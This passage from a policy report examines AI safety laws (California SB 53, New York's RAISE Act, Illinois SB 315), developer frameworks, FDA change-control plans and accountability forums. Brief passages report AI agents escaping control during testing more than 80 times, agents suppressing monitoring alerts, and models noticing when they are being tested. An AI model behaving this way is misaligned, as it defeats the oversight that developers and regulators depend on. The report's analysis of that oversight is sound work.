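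The California law adds a duty for large developers to comply with their own frameworks. Suppose Alder counts as a large developer and its framework says it won't release a model that solves more than 20 hacking tasks. If Alder then releases a model that solves 31, it has broken the law as well as its promise, and California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million.

Birch, which prefers not to set limits, would also have to publish a framework. It could write that it judges hacking ability on all the available evidence and applies suitable safeguards. The Attorney General would find it very hard to prove that Birch had broken that rule. Birch might be in trouble for not describing any thresholds, but a vague description is much safer for it than a number. The law therefore gives developers a reason to be less precise than they would have been in a voluntary policy.

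Alder could also change the rule. SB 53 gives a developer that makes a material change to its framework 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Alder could raise its limit to 35 on 1 June, release the model on 3 June and explain the change on 30 June. The wording appears to allow this, although Alder couldn't meanwhile claim to have met its old limit. Under the test applied earlier to developers' frameworks, a fair revision comes before the relevant result and has an independent reviewer, but SB 53 requires neither.

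A large developer must publish a report when it releases a model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so. The report must also include basic details such as the languages the model supports and the developer's web address. The developer can instead publish the same information in a system card.

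SB 53 requires a developer to give written reasons for a material change to its safety framework and for any redaction, but not for releasing a model. The developer's report also doesn't have to say who decided on the release or what else they considered. The redaction rule is a good one. The developer has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

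SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except those made reasonably and in good faith. This gives some legal force to what developers say in system cards and blog posts. The ban is less useful against rationalisations, because many of them are true. For example, Birch could still truthfully cite its filters' 95% block rate, unless its wording misled readers about how it manages the risk.

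The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, and large developers must give them a way to complain anonymously within the company. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

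According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 took a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency and was much narrower than an earlier bill the governor had vetoed. SB 53 once included independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them, according to a California Legislature analysis of the amendments.

### New rules in New York and audits in Illinois

New York's RAISE Act mostly repeats California's wording. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The original version set maximum penalties of $10 million for a developer's first violation and $30 million for each later one. The amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

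California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" its thresholds, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Birch's sentence about judging all the evidence would be harder to defend under New York's wording, though a court would have to decide how much harder.

New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law, funded by the large developers. The office can make rules, and the act expressly allows it to consider further reporting and publication requirements, including having developers send it their frameworks. If developers had to send these before testing and include their pass marks, New York would have something close to a registry for AI safety tests. The act doesn't require the office to go that far, and it is uncertain whether the office's rulemaking power would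 cover unpublished test plans.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. California had dropped the idea of requiring audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit start a year later. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a vendor's summary, lists the same penalties as New York's law.

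The engrossed bill, which predates the signed act, sets out how an audit would work. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including the unredacted originals of published documents, although the developer can require it to read them on the premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

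The report must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements and explain the reasons for it. One requirement is to comply with the framework, so an auditor who found that Alder had sold a model over its limit would have to report that, along with Alder's rationale. Of the provisions in the three state laws, this is the closest to checking published results against a registered plan, which medical journals often failed to do.

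The audit has two weaknesses. It is annual, so customers could have been using the model for a year before anyone discovered the deviation. The auditor also checks only whether the developer complied, not whether its thresholds were adequate, so Alder could pass with a limit of 90 tasks out of 100.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. Congress could override part of that standard, since SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

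### How OpenAI maps its practice to these duties

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. It is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the safety framework that the European Code requires.

| Duty | OpenAI's provision | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Define thresholds (SB 53 and the Code) | Three tiers of ability each for hacking, weapons and loss of control | The scores that indicate a tier |
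| Decide whether risk is acceptable (the Code) | No deployment above acceptable levels unless extra safeguards "sufficiently minimize risk" | The acceptable level |
| Give reasons for proceeding (the Code) | A documented justification, with conditions under which it may fail | Whether the public will see it |
| Report at release (SB 53) | A model report, with details in system cards or elsewhere | How much detail |
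| Explain material changes (SB 53) | A public changelog within 30 days, and oversight by two boards or their committees | Any notice before the change |
| Keep the model report current (the Code) | A decision on updating it every six months for the most capable models | When a change in ability is "material" |

OpenAI's framework has some strong provisions. It treats the result of a single attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as a minimum for what the model can do, because better prompts and tools may draw out more later. Outsiders can also check the framework's changelog and its dates without the company's help.

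The outsider would have much more trouble with the tiers. OpenAI calls its hacking thresholds "measurable", but the middle one depends on whether a model gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift" against "reasonably hardened" targets. Its tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory. OpenAI is still developing a way to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, such as large-scale interference in elections, and expects to rely mainly on monitoring for it after release. A developer can evidently publish a framework that covers every risk on the legal list before it has a working criterion for each.

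In September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in the *Preparedness Framework*. The third hacking tier in the May document has the same definition, and there is no fourth tier. Because the Code calls for at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, OpenAI would need to add one or justify using a different kind of criterion.

Because OpenAI has two frameworks, it is also unclear which of its promises are enforceable. Its rule about halting development of a Critical model is in the *Preparedness Framework* and has no explicit equivalent in the governance framework. California penalises a developer for breaking "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has named the governance framework as that document. The Attorney General could argue that both documents count, and the ban on misleading statements covers what OpenAI says in either. Still, a company may find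 it easier to drop its strictest promises if it keeps them in a separate policy.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The FDA reviews most AI medical devices before companies can sell them, and significant changes normally need another review. But manufacturers want to retrain their AI software whenever they get better data. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and if it agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

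The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan for modifying a device into three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company intends to make, all within the device's existing purpose. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and deliver the update, and includes the acceptance criteria each change must meet. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

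Suppose a company called Cedar sells software that flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so radiologists look at those images first. Hospitals are buying new X-ray machines whose images look slightly different, so Cedar expects it will need to retrain the software.

| Part of the plan | Cedar's version |
|---|---|
| Described change | Retrain on images from new X-ray machines, with the same purpose, users and type of scan |
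| Test | 1,000 new-machine X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data. Of these, 400 show a collapsed lung. The staff who train the software can't see them. |
| Acceptance criteria | The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 88% for collapsed lungs found, and above 85% for other X-rays correctly left unflagged |
| Decision rule | Pass: install the update. Fail: record the failure and keep the current version. |
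| Impact assessment | Retraining could make the software worse on older machines, so each update also has to pass the original test on their images |

Cedar's first update finds 372 of the 400 collapsed lungs (93%) and correctly leaves 546 of the other 600 X-rays unflagged (91%). The lower ends of the intervals are about 90% and 88%. The update also passes the test on older machines, so Cedar installs it without asking the FDA.

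The next update finds 360 collapsed lungs, or 90%, but the lower end of the interval is only about 87%. That is below the 88% pass mark, so Cedar can't install the update under the plan. Cedar also can't quietly lower the pass mark to 86%, because changing the plan generally requires another FDA review. Alder, by contrast, could raise its own limit two days before a release and explain why later.

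Then Cedar's engineers find that the software can also spot broken ribs. Flagging them would be a new purpose that the plan doesn't cover, so Cedar would normally need a new application. An unplanned change such as a clearer menu font would fall under the ordinary rules, which require an application only if the change is significant. If Cedar skips a required review, it can't lawfully sell the changed device.

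The plan has most parts of a good criterion, including a decision rule and a deposit with an outside body that can refuse it. The FDA also settles in advance which changes need a new review, whereas under SB 53 each developer describes how it decides when a modified model needs a new report. But the FDA doesn't usually check each result before an update goes out. Cedar runs the test and keeps the records, and an inspector may not read them until much later. Cedar could also test twenty retrained versions on the same 1,000 X-rays until one passes, unless the protocol limits how often it can use those X-rays.

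The plan works because Cedar's software only detects collapsed lungs, so the FDA can compare the number it finds with the harm from missing one. The developer of a general-purpose model can describe how it will retrain the model but can't predict every ability the retraining will produce, so a regulator couldn't safely approve the next Astra based on a plan written for the current one.

A regulator could more easily use such plans for safeguards. Developers often retrain the classifiers that block requests for help with weapons or hacking, and a classifier performs a narrow task, much like Cedar's. A developer and a regulator could agree that each new version may be used only if it blocks a stated share of attacks in a sealed test set and lets through a stated share of harmless requests. A change to the underlying model would fall outside the plan and need its own assessment, because an old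 classifier may not be good enough for a more capable model.

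## When a record makes a developer answerable

Cedar, the imaginary maker of X-ray software, has to explain its test plan to an agency that can question or reject the plan and stop Cedar from selling the device. Alder and Birch could write equally careful documents without ever having to answer questions about them.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is the person or body the actor answers to. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can question the actor and judge its answers. The actor may then face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as a damaged reputation. The forum doesn't have to punish the actor, but it must be possible for a bad answer to have consequences.

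Publishing a record meets only the first part of this definition. Suppose Birch puts its six-page explanation online, and a reader notices that Birch tested its filters only in English. She can email the company, but it can ignore her, so Birch doesn't yet have to defend its reasons. Publication still matters, because a body with real powers may read the document or hear about it from someone like her.

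### Explaining before and after a decision

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments in which researchers told some participants they would have to justify their judgements to someone. This improved people's thinking only under certain conditions. They were most self-critical when they learned about the audience before forming an opinion and didn't know what the audience thought. It also helped if they believed the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy and had a legitimate reason to ask.

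Participants who knew the audience's views tended to adopt them, which takes little thought. Those who had committed themselves to a position before learning they would have to explain it tended to look for arguments in their own defence. People who expected to answer for how they reached a decision weighed the options more evenly than people who expected to answer only for how it turned out. Those answering only for the outcome were also more likely to keep backing a failing plan, since a late success would vindicate them.

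A memo written for a chief executive who has already promised customers a launch date is unlikely to be carefully reasoned, because its writers know which answer he wants. Alder would do better to tell its safety group, before anyone sees a test result, that an outside expert will question its members on how they weighed the evidence. The expert shouldn't reveal beforehand whether she thinks the model is safe.

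Having to justify a decision can also make thinking worse. In some of the experiments, it led people to give weight to irrelevant details or pick the option easiest to defend. Most participants had little to lose, whereas a release decision involves careers and a great deal of money. The review is therefore more useful for deciding when and to whom a developer should have to explain itself than for estimating how much difference this would make.

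### Judging an agency on its original reasons

US courts have decades of practice in judging written reasons. When someone challenges a federal agency's decision, a court generally considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time.

The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering the company's reorganisation. The commission refused to let those shares convert into stock in the new company on the same terms as everyone else's, because it believed that earlier court decisions forbade such purchases. The Supreme Court disagreed. The commission's lawyers had also defended the order by citing its experience with reorganisations, but the Court refused to consider a reason the commission hadn't relied on when it made the order, and sent the case back. The commission reached the same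 result, this time giving its own policy reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court reviewed the federal road safety agency's decision to scrap a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had reasoned that nearly all carmakers would choose automatic belts, that drivers could detach many of these, and that the rule would therefore save few lives. The Court held that the agency should have considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. An agency has to examine the relevant evidence and explain how its choice follows from the facts.

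In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government's stated reason for its decision was not the real one. The Secretary of Commerce wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents, many of which the government handed over only during the lawsuit, showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office and that his staff had looked for a department that would request it. A majority of the Supreme Court accepted that adding the question could be a reasonable choice on the evidence, but a different majority found that the stated reason appeared to be contrived and sent the decision back to the department. The government then dropped the question.

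No US court reviews a private company's release decision in this way, but a law or an auditor's contract could require a similar review. OpenAI would then have to defend the release of Astra using reasons it had recorded by 3 September 2026, and explain why it rejected the obvious alternative of keeping the model with a small group of users for longer. If internal messages showed that it had settled on the release date before the safety results came in, it couldn't rely on those results as its reason.

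The cases also show that such a rule can achieve little by itself. The utility managers won in 1943 but lost in 1947, because an agency whose reasons are rejected can often try again with better ones. The census decision failed only because a court could make the government produce documents it hadn't meant to share.

### Who can question a developer

Eight kinds of forum might hold an AI developer to its record. Most have either good information or strong powers, but not both.

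| Forum | What it sees | What it may ask | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards and internal safety committees | Potentially everything, though in practice often what staff bring to them | Anything | A board can stop a release or dismiss executives. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend. |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Internal data, models and some staff | Questions within the agreed scope | A critical report, subject to redaction |
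| Auditors (in Illinois, from 2028) | Unredacted documents | Whether the developer followed its framework | A report of deviations, which officials can act on |
| Regulators and attorneys general | Required filings, plus whatever they demand | Questions the company may be legally bound to answer | Fines or a lawsuit; in the EU, also a model's withdrawal |
| Courts | Evidence that the parties obtain and present | Whatever bears on the legal claim | Orders, penalties and damages |
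| Investors | The prospectus and later filings | Questions to management, with stronger rights in a lawsuit | Sale of shares, votes and claims for losses |
| Employees | Their own work and internal discussions | Whatever colleagues will answer | Refusal, resignation or a legally protected report |
| The public | Published documents | Anything, but the company needn't reply | Bad publicity, lost customers and pressure on politicians |

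A board has the best combination of access and power, so its independence matters. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company and is supposed to put the public's benefit first. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The campaign is openly critical of OpenAI, but anyone can check the overlap. A director who approved a release on the company's board would have to question the same decision on the foundation's board.

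Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors, but other groups can limit its power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share-listing documents, thezvi reports that the founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. He concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside shareholders can't outvote the founders on ordinary matters, so their main sanction is to sell their shares.

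Embedded evaluators see much more than ordinary outsiders. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to the critical newsletter techtrenches.dev. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

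That is an important finding, and outsiders could hardly have made it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR was also measuring the pace of development, not examining why Anthropic released a particular model. An evaluator with the same access could examine a release decision if its contract allowed it to ask for the criterion, the dates and the objections. Its only sanction would still be an unfavourable report, and it would need the company's invitation to return.

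In the spring of 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that officials had no specific legal authority to block the model and no stated threshold for doing so. Their leverage was that Anthropic didn't want to worsen its relationship with the government. Pressure like that may well change a company's decision, but the developer can't show that it has met a standard if nobody has written one down.

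### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks, came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog with no power to enforce the law. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as having reached the High level for hacking. At that level, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

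OpenAI replied that the Midas Project, the watchdog, had misread the framework, although it also called the wording "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods. The company had published this interpretation in the system card released with the model. OpenAI's indirect tests and its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release, and a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode said the rule didn't look ambiguous to him.

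OpenAI applied different burdens of proof to the two abilities. Its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had High hacking ability, but assumed it did because it couldn't rule this out. For autonomy, OpenAI relied on the model not having demonstrated the ability, though it admitted having no definitive test. If it had asked whether it could rule out autonomy, it might have had to add the safeguards. A forum with the power to question OpenAI could have asked why the burden changed, and an answer written before the release would have been much more useful than one written afterwards.

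California's Attorney General has that power, but his office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of further violations. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to assigning each new model a tier for every risk the framework covers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra didn't contain these tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied, and pointed to its separate *Preparedness Framework*, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control.

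This accusation is easier to judge than the first, because readers can check whether the system card includes a tier. It is still unclear whether OpenAI had promised to publish the tiers or only to assign them, and whether it assigned them privately. An official could settle that by asking for the documents.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies verify the companies' claims. In both disputes, a nonprofit did the publicly visible verification. No public enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have followed either complaint.

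### California's lawsuit

California did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His two claims rest on older, broader laws. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about safety, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance.

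The lawsuit shows what a forum with legal powers can do. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. IBTimes UK's *California sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and not all of them were attacks.

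Bonta is asking for a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled. The other remedies could matter much more, because the state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

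OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. It also says it has published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

### A federal inquiry and a voluntary accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It gave no details. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) notes that the agency hadn't said whether it had found any violations. The inquiry also covers METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*), so an organisation that questions developers may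 have to answer the FTC's questions.

In October, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards and some marketing material, and reportedly plans to question top executives. With both kinds of document, officials can compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its staff were writing at the time, much as the judges did in the census case. The FTC doesn't appear to have announced any findings by the end of November.

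Ruberry (2026) points out in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the confirmation came one day after leading AI companies signed a "self-regulatory" accord at the White House. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

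The accord could therefore add people who question developers, but it gives none of them the power to penalize. Anthropic and OpenAI have already let in outside evaluators, which is part of what the accord recommends. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body for early 2027, according to thezvi. That body could become a stronger forum if it published its criteria and could expel members for breaking them.

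Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doesn't think voluntary measures are enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how quickly companies can use new models to build better ones. He also discloses that Anthropic had slowed some of its own work.

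### Anthropic's two delays

Amodei described two separate delays, which some news reports merged. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model, and paused the general release of some new frontier models. Johnson begins by reporting that the company is delaying a model's public release to give researchers six more weeks to develop protections, but the six weeks apply to pretraining. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* correctly treats the two delays as separate.

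| | Postponed pretraining | Paused general releases |
|---|---|---|
| Length | At least six weeks, from November to January | Until the safeguards improve |
| Reason | To protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment | The classifiers that detect misuse weren't good enough for more capable models |
| Original date | Not published | Not published |
| Standard for going ahead | "A higher standard", without details | Not published |
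| Work that continues | Smaller-scale research | Sale of models already released |

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it works, so someone who steals them has the model. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic says that no incident prompted it to postpone training. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and that it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. These details make the delay more believable, because moving researchers off the next model is expensive, but they all come from Anthropic.

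Outsiders still can't tell how long the delay was, because none of them saw the November date. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. If so, the company could call an ordinary gap in its schedule a pause. Another commenter replies that a whistleblower would probably expose this. That is plausible, because many employees must know the schedule, but the absence of a whistleblower would be weak evidence that the delay was genuine.

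The missing standard is a bigger problem than the missing date. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If training starts in January, outsiders won't know whether the company met the standard it had in mind in November or settled for less. In February, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, so outsiders also have no earlier rule to check the decision against.

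The paused releases may become easier to check once the models come out, because Anthropic could then publish the pass mark and the classifiers' scores from before and after the pause. Readers would still need to know which models it had held back. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause didn't apply to every model.

### What the prospectus adds

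According to the newsletter techtrenches.dev, Anthropic disclosed in a prospectus filed publicly on 26 October that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". A prospectus tells potential investors about a company's business and risks. The newsletter treats this delay as the one that Amodei announced five weeks after the filing, which seems very likely.

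This earlier statement shows that Anthropic made the decision by 26 October, so Amodei didn't invent it for his essay. The statement also carries legal risk, because people who buy shares in a US listing can sue the company over a materially false or misleading statement in its registration documents, generally without proving that it meant to deceive. For this reason, techtrenches.dev, which is scathing about the essay, accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

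The prospectus also lets readers compare Anthropic's reasons. According to the newsletter, the company told investors that it wanted to protect the model's weights from theft. In November, Amodei added alignment as a main reason. Anthropic may have shortened the explanation for investors, or it may have found more to do once the delay began. Someone entitled to question the company could ask which reason would have been enough by itself.

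Anthropic also admitted to investors that its safety testing has limits. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes a draft in which the company calls models' awareness of being tested "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a warning that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

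But as far as press accounts show, the prospectus contains neither the original date nor the standard for resuming. Investors' interests also differ from the public's, since investors can sue over losses on their shares but not over a danger that never affected the price. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay.

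Anthropic could still let outsiders check whether it had met its security and alignment standard when the delay ended. Before January, it could give METR a dated copy of the standard, the original schedule and the results so far. METR could then publish one sentence stating whether Anthropic had met the standard when training began, which wouldn't help a thief steal the weights.

Anthropic's new waiting period needs the same kind of check. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, so somebody has to decide which projects qualify as safety research. An embedded evaluator could decide by reading a log of the jobs that used the model.

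### Would lawsuits make the records worse?

Every forum in the table relies on developers writing down things that may embarrass them. But a lawyer at Alder might advise the head of red teaming to raise her objection by phone, because a written warning would be the best evidence against the company if a thief later used the model to empty people's bank accounts. On this view, records become less useful as the consequences for developers become more severe.

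Recent cases partly support this worry. The Associated Press reports that Bonta, in his lawsuit, cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. State attorneys general had already used public accounts of the Hugging Face test when they threatened "decisive action" in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). The Florida Attorney General is trying to hold Sam Altman personally liable for harm to Floridians. An executive who reads that may be reluctant to be named in the record as the person who accepted a risk.

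One reply is to let developers report in confidence. American pilots can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which removes names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. AI developers could report near misses to a technical body that doesn't bring lawsuits. But the public would have to trust this body to act, as it already has to trust California's emergency office with the confidential summaries developers file under SB 53.

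Lawmakers can also protect certain documents from use in court. In the United States, people suing for damages after an air crash can't use the official accident board's report as evidence, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. For AI, a law could protect a written objection made before a release but leave test results, dates and the decision available to courts. Auditors and the company's board would still see the objection. The protection shouldn't cover everything, because a company could then hide damaging test results by attaching them to an objection.

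A legislature could also make it riskier to leave an objection out of the record, by raising either the penalty or the chance of discovery. Suppose that recording the red team's objection gives Alder a 2% chance of losing an extra $100 million in court, an expected cost of $2 million. If Alder leaves it out, there is a 10% chance that someone will find out. The penalty would have to exceed $20 million before recording the objection cost less than omitting it. Even if the omission violated SB 53, the maximum penalty would be $1 million. If auditors interviewed the red team and raised the chance of discovery to 80%, the penalty would only have to exceed $2.5 million.

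Anthropic's prospectus suggests that penalties for omission can draw out information. Securities law can punish a company for leaving out an important fact as well as for stating a false one, and Anthropic disclosed its delay to investors before announcing it publicly. The drawback is a very long document, with 93 pages of risks by CBS News's count. A company that mainly fears omissions will list every danger without indicating which ones worried it most. A release record can limit this by requiring a few specific entries, as Alder's does.

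The objection about lawsuits is therefore strongest where the law punishes a company mainly for writing down a risk. It is much weaker against penalties for a false date, a missing test run or a deleted objection, since an honest developer can avoid those by keeping an accurate record. OpenAI seems to accept that some legal duties are useful. It had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state in August to make the law stronger.

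## How the practices become ceremonial

Penalties for false dates and deleted objections don't apply to a developer that keeps an accurate record and ignores it. Suppose Alder runs its 100 hacking tasks as promised, reports the score correctly and files every document on time, but its chief executive would have sold the model whatever the score. This is ceremonial compliance, in which a company follows a required procedure that has no influence on its decision.

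Other kinds of failure can look much the same from outside. The table compares them, using Alder's limit of 20 tasks.

| Case | What Alder does | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Open breach | Sells a model that solved 31 tasks, against its own rule | The score and the sale |
| Deception | Reports 17 tasks when the model solved 31 | The original test log |
| Honest failure | Would have obeyed a bad score, but the tasks missed something the model can do | The missed ability, once someone uses it |
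| Ceremonial compliance | Correctly reports 17 tasks, but would also have sold the model at 31 | Perhaps nothing, until a model fails |

In the ceremonial case, every document is true. A sincere developer would also have released the model, because it passed, so an outsider can't tell from this release whether the developer was sincere. The difference appears only when a model fails, or when internal messages show, as they did in the census case, that the decision had already been made.

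Practices can become ceremonial without anyone planning it. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. It found that companies under identical pressure separated their policies from their practice for different reasons, and sometimes without intending to. At Alder, the safety team might assume that the executives read its reports, while the executives assume that the team would phone if anything were seriously wrong, so the launch goes ahead without anyone using the report.

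### Why organisations adopt procedures they don't use

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the classic sociological explanation. It argues that an organisation gains legitimacy by adopting what its society believes a properly run organisation has, such as a planning department or a safety policy. Legitimacy helps it attract money and survive, whether or not these things improve its work. But the procedures often get in the way of the work or conflict with one another, so the organisation keeps them for show and lets the work carry on separately, which sociologists call decoupling. It also avoids close inspection, because an inspector might find that the work doesn't follow the procedures.

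A safety framework fits this pattern well. Alder gets most of the benefit on the day it publishes one, when customers, recruits and officials see that it has a policy. Most of the downside comes later, if a model fails a test and the company has to delay a launch. A developer that never expects to delay a launch therefore still has a good reason to publish a framework.

Auditing may not solve this problem. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often can't examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. Organisations respond by producing records that auditors can check. An auditor at Alder could confirm that three people signed the test report without knowing whether the 100 tasks measure hacking ability.

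Courts can also accept practices that are only ceremonial. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied American laws against workplace discrimination, which left it unclear what employers had to do. Employers responded by writing equal-opportunity policies and setting up grievance procedures. Over time, judges came to accept these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to write the standard they were supposed to meet. The same could happen under California's SB 53, which lets developers write their own frameworks. If most of them settle on a safety committee and a "holistic judgment", a court may accept that as what a responsible developer does. No court has yet ruled on the question.

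*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. An organisation may fail to follow its policy, or it may follow a policy that doesn't serve its purpose. Alder would be an example of the second kind if it held back every model that solved more than 20 tasks, but the tasks had little to do with real attacks.

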